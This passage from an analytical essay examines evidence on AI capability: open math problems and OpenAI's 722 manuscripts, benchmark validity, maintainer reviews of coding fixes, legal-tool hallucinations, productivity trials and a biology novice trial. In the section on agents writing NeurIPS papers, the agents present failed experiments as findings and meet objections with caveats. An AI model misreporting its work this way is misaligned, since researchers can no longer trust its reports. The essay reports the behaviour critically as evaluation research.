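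Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks how large the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers must be if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, and the largest of the first n is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set could not be smaller than this by more than some fixed factor. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fixed factor, there is a set whose largest number is smaller by more than that factor.

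Astra had already produced the disproof in the official run, but Epoch AI didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over the limit. The harness had underestimated the cost because it used the prices of Sol, which are about half as high as Astra's. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. The correction is reasonable, though Adamczewski and Bloom concede that Astra might have worked differently if the harness had shown it the true remaining budget.

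The test may also understate mathematical ability. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model could find a correct argument for one of Bloom's problems but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

### The 722 manuscripts

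On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one of those problems, the published results cover about 9% of them. The share the model solved correctly could be higher, because OpenAI left out less significant results, or lower, because some published proofs may be wrong.

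A rough count of the problems attempted is better than none, but we can infer little about the model's range from it unless we also know what the problems were. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. If it did, it may have chosen problems that suited it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about whether the model had posed any of the problems.

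Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure covers only papers whose faults were noticed almost immediately, so it is not an error rate.

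By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

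Bloom's list provides a separate check on part of the release. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's manuscripts. Bloom had chosen the problems before the release, so OpenAI couldn't have picked them for being solvable. Even if the manuscripts accounted for all 17, they would cover only a quarter of the list, but OpenAI may not have tried every problem. Astra had solved 3% of the list in the official run less than two months earlier. The unreleased model is probably much stronger, but it didn't work under Epoch AI's limits, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to spending.

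Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The accompanying paper may also not match the proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. But people who study the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

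The Navier–Stokes result may also have depended on human help. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. According to a Moneycontrol report cited in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026), more than 10,000 agents worked on the solution for 88 hours. Even if OpenAI's denial is true, the result came from a very large and expensive system, and a customer with one chat window shouldn't expect to repeat it.

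### Who chose, who counted and who checked

| Case | Who chose the problems | What the public knows about failures | Who checked the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Erdős problems, 2025 | OpenAI researchers, from Bloom's site | The posts gave only successes and partial progress | Bloom, after the announcement |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians, from their own unpublished work | Results for all ten problems | Thirty expert referees |
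| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, in advance | All official failures, and a count of the extra ones | Lean |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, possibly with the model | The approximate number of problems tried | Lean for about 42% of main results, and some outside experts |

FrontierMath Erdős and the second round of First Proof support conclusions about success rates because the organisers chose the set of problems in advance and reported the result for each one. The 722 manuscripts contain far more mathematics, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on a problem someone else chose.

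An AI system's contribution is often harder to establish outside mathematics than within it. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements can be true, since an AI system can help with a discovery that people have largely made already. To judge how much credit Claude deserves, one would need to compare what the group shared with what Claude produced afterwards. Laboratory tests could confirm that the enzymes work as described, but not who discovered them. A claim that Claude made the discovery on its own would need evidence that it reached the result without the group's findings.

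### A peak or a range

People have good reason to be impressed by these feats. A model may do well on a public benchmark because it has seen the answers, but it can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. If the proof also passes a reliable check, the faulty answer keys that spoil many benchmarks don't matter. A model that could only recall published solutions would have almost no chance of solving one of Bloom's problems, so a single success practically rules out recall as the explanation.

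An AI system's solution to an open problem can still have a modest explanation. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. In September 2026, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*).

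A feat also shows a system's best result, while general capability concerns how well it performs across many tasks. Jenne and colleagues tried to measure performance across many problems within mathematics. They randomly selected 200 recent papers and gave GPT-5.6 Sol one conjecture from each. They passed unresolved conjectures, along with the earlier attempts, to Sol Pro and then to Astra Pro. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, at a median cost of under $2 per attempt. Another copy of the same model checked these, and 84% passed, which would resolve about half of the 200 conjectures.

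That rate is remarkable if the answers are right, but no expert has verified them. Some also miss the point of the question. One proposed counterexample was the trivial group, a group with a single element, which the conjecture was probably never meant to cover. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check, roughly 60% were objects a specialist would routinely try.

Models from the same two generations answered perhaps half of a set of open conjectures in one study and solved at most 3% of the problems in another. Neither figure is the true success rate on "open problems", because conjectures in recent papers vary enormously in difficulty and Bloom deliberately chose the hardest. Someone who heard only about the disproof of Erdős's first serious problem might wrongly expect Astra to solve nearly anything easier, while someone who heard only that it failed on 66 of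 68 problems might wrongly think it useless for research.

A single verified achievement is most useful as evidence against a claim that AI can never do something. One success refutes the claim that language models could never settle an important open problem, however many attempts it took. A claim of general capability is broad, so it needs evidence from many kinds of task, including ones that the developer didn't choose. Proofs of hundreds of theorems in algebra and geometry are evidence only about mathematics, where a computer can often recognise a correct answer and discard thousands of bad ones. A system that advises a patient or runs a building site can rarely have its answers checked this way, and its failures may do harm before anyone detects them.

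## Studies of performance in actual use

A law firm or software company considering buying an AI system has to predict how well it will do the firm's own work, where a computer can rarely check answers the way it checks a proof. The chain of inferences from a test score ends with the claim that the system will be useful in practice. Predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts performance on something else that matters, bears on that claim. Reynolds argues that a chain of inferences may not be justified even if each inference in it is, so someone has to measure usefulness in practice directly.

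Benchmark scores can correctly rank models without predicting how much work they will do. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark and do acceptable work on 10%, 20% and 30% of a firm's tasks. The scores rank the models correctly, but a manager who expects the best one to handle 80% of the tasks will overestimate its share by 50 percentage points.

Researchers have compared benchmark scores with a model's scores on other tasks, with experts' judgements of its work, and with the results people get when they use it. Comparisons with other tasks cost the least to run but are the furthest from actual use. Trials with users are much closer to actual use, but their results depend on the users as well as the model.

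### Scores on other tasks

An average of many benchmarks can predict scores on a new one quite well, as Zhu found for tests of economically useful work. A benchmark for a single ability may predict less well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for common sense by giving 23 open-weight models from six families four popular commonsense benchmarks, on topics such as how people react to one another and what everyday objects can do. The models also took eight smaller tests of tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as working out what someone with a false belief will think, understanding an indirect request, or recognising sarcasm.

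Researchers, including Gevers and Daelemans themselves in the case of WinoGrande, had already repaired all four benchmarks by removing or rewording bad questions. The models mostly ranked in the same order on the repaired versions as on the originals, and the repaired versions were no better overall at predicting scores on the eight tests. The reworded WinoGrande was clearly worse. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with scores on the false-belief test, compared with 0.88 for the original. Repairs can make a benchmark measure the same narrow skill more accurately, but they don't necessarily make it better at predicting other abilities.

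Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether the commonsense scores added anything to a general measure of how good a model is. After they adjusted for each model's size, family, and scores on tests of grammar, science and mathematics, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and any of the eight tests remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models and so many adjustments, the study could easily have missed a real connection.

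In a different analysis, Gevers and Daelemans predicted each model family's scores using only data from the other five families. Adding commonsense scores improved the predictions on a few tests. On the false-belief test, predictions based only on model size and the control tests were worse than guessing the average for every model. With commonsense scores added, the best predictions explained 48% of the variation. On a test of physical plausibility, adding them raised this figure from 4% to 45%. On sarcasm, every prediction was worse than guessing the average.

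The benchmarks were little help in choosing a model. Among 23 models, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tests by an average of six places, compared with about 7.7 if the two rankings were unrelated. The benchmarks' labels didn't help much either, since benchmarks didn't generally predict tests of the same kind of common sense better than tests of other kinds.

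Some of this weakness may come from the eight tests. The smallest has 31 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, which can hide a real relationship. The models were also fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters. And the eight tests are still tests, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown how the models behave in ordinary use.

### Experts' judgements of the work

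The maintainers of a software project decide which code to accept, and they care about more than whether it passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each fix. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%.

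After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were on average 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 fixes and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. Calculated from METR's unadjusted gap of 35 points, the adjusted gap would still be substantial across that interval, at about 16 points at the bottom and 30 at the top.

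Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. A benchmark score of 60% doesn't mean a model will resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided, but the study didn't measure how many it could resolve after a round of comments.

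In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much bigger task, which was to write papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and powerful computers for its experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as reviewers would.

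The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the authors' initial ones.

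The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with the results. They dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. The set-up included an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

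Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so we don't know how well a good one would have done. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team did repeat one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's own harness and saw most of the same failings, so a poor match between model and harness probably isn't the main explanation.

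The rejections count against the claim that these agents could do open-ended research on their own, but much less against the claim that they would be useful to a researcher who chose the data, decided when to abandon an idea, and left the engineering to the agent.

Experts have also tested database-backed legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three such tools in spring 2024. They registered the questions in advance so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look worst. Legal experts graded every answer, counting it as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said.

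| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | over 17% |

With 202 questions, the hallucination rates have standard errors of about 3 percentage points. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave no complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

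The vendor's claim was true in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the mistake.

The databases did help, because all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without one. About a third of the questions concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law, and a tenth rested on a false premise, so a lawyer who asks a different mix of questions would see a different error rate. The results refute the advertising of the time, but the tools have changed since 2024, so the results don't show how often today's versions are wrong.

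### Results for users

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Fortune reports that the programmers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Many people found the result surprising because the best models of the time could solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

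*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found the opposite. It combined experiments at three companies, with 4,867 programmers in total, some of whom got an early tool that suggests code as they type. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points. Both results can be true, because METR's programmers knew their projects unusually well and so may have had less to gain from suggestions, and because METR measured the time per task instead of the number of tasks.

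The slowdown METR found in its first trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase), and by an estimated 4% among the 47 newcomers (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

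METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the programmers who valued AI most were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

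Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take 9 hours each and three take 2 hours each, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of a trial because doing them by hand would be painful, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

Time saved can also differ from value added. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. The two answers can differ because people take on different tasks once AI makes them easy. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but that might not have been worth building without AI. Surveys can cover such changes, but they rely on self-reports, and the programmers in the first trial were wrong even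 about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

The largest public trial of AI in a biology laboratory showed a similar gap between test scores and results. By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, which raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, of whom 77 were randomly assigned to use leading models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence.

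Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it to AI multiplying that rate by 2.6. People with AI did better on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis they devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

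The chat records partly explain these results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because much laboratory work is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

### From written code to finished software

Even if AI makes someone much faster at one task, the final product may not improve as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from simple code completion to agents that work alone.

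| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% after programmers adopted AI coding tools, but releases rose by only 30%. The study covered so many programmers that sampling error is a smaller worry than the lack of random assignment. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, and the tool would get credit for work they would have done anyway. The study found no sign that adopters were already speeding up beforehand, and as a further check it ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These checks make the problem less likely but can't rule it out.

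They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it. In their model, the output of one stage is combined with human effort at the next, and the data suggest that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If we give the two equal weight for illustration, their estimate of how poor implies

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of work arriving from the AI-assisted stage, H is human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A grew without limit, output would rise by only 26%. An AI system that wrote unlimited perfect code would hardly do better than the current ones until something also relieved the reviewers.

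Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and they didn't include software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

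### What a gap between score and outcome means

A disappointing outcome is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if something else could have caused it. But anyone can blame the users for a failed trial, just as anyone can call a failed test unfair. Millière and Rathkopf's condition for excusing a failure applies here too, so someone should show that the other factor actually lowered performance.

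The studies differ in how well they separate the models' limits from other causes of poor results. The GitHub data track losses from stage to stage. These appear mostly after the code is written, so a low number of releases is weak evidence about coding ability. In the biology trial, both the novices and the models contributed to the problems. Novices with poor manual skills would have struggled even with perfect advice, but the wrong DNA sequences were the models' mistakes. An expert using the same models might have spotted those mistakes or asked better questions. Running the trial with experts as well as novices would help separate the models' knowledge from novices' ability to draw on it.

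Good outcomes can mislead in the same way. If a careful lawyer corrects every false citation an AI tool produces before a memo goes out, the client gets a good memo even though the tool is poor. Someone who judged the tool by the finished memos would credit it with the lawyer's competence, and might then give it to people who don't check its citations.

Trials also take so long that the models tested are out of date when the results appear. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. METR's study of maintainers came out in March 2026 and tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kirgis and colleagues published more quickly, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of their paper. None of these studies shows that current models would fail in the same way.

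Higher benchmark scores since then also don't show that current models would succeed. Mid-2025 models already did very well on biology benchmarks, but novices who used them had no clear advantage on the main outcome, so the question stays open until someone repeats the trial. Kirgis and colleagues designed their method to be repeated using the new unpublished papers from each conference. Designing studies this way may be the most practical way to keep such evidence current.

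### When use reveals more than the tests

Most of these studies start with a success on a test or in an advertisement and check whether it holds up, so they are much better at finding abilities wrongly credited to AI than abilities wrongly denied to it. For example, the maintainers in METR's study mainly reviewed fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted failed fixes as unacceptable. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one of the problems. This suggests that few of the failed fixes were valid, but the sample is very small, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions.

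AI systems have sometimes shown more ability in real work than people expected. Before the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, nine of 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except the harness bug. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol's successes in mathematics made its low score on ARC-AGI-3 look suspicious.

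Like other single feats, these cases don't show how often systems succeed, but they do show that a system can do better than a low score or a pessimistic forecast suggests when it has days to work, a full set of tools and the chance to correct its mistakes. To find out how often tests understate ability, researchers could give models real tasks of the kinds they score badly on, under normal working conditions, and have practitioners judge the results without knowing who produced them.
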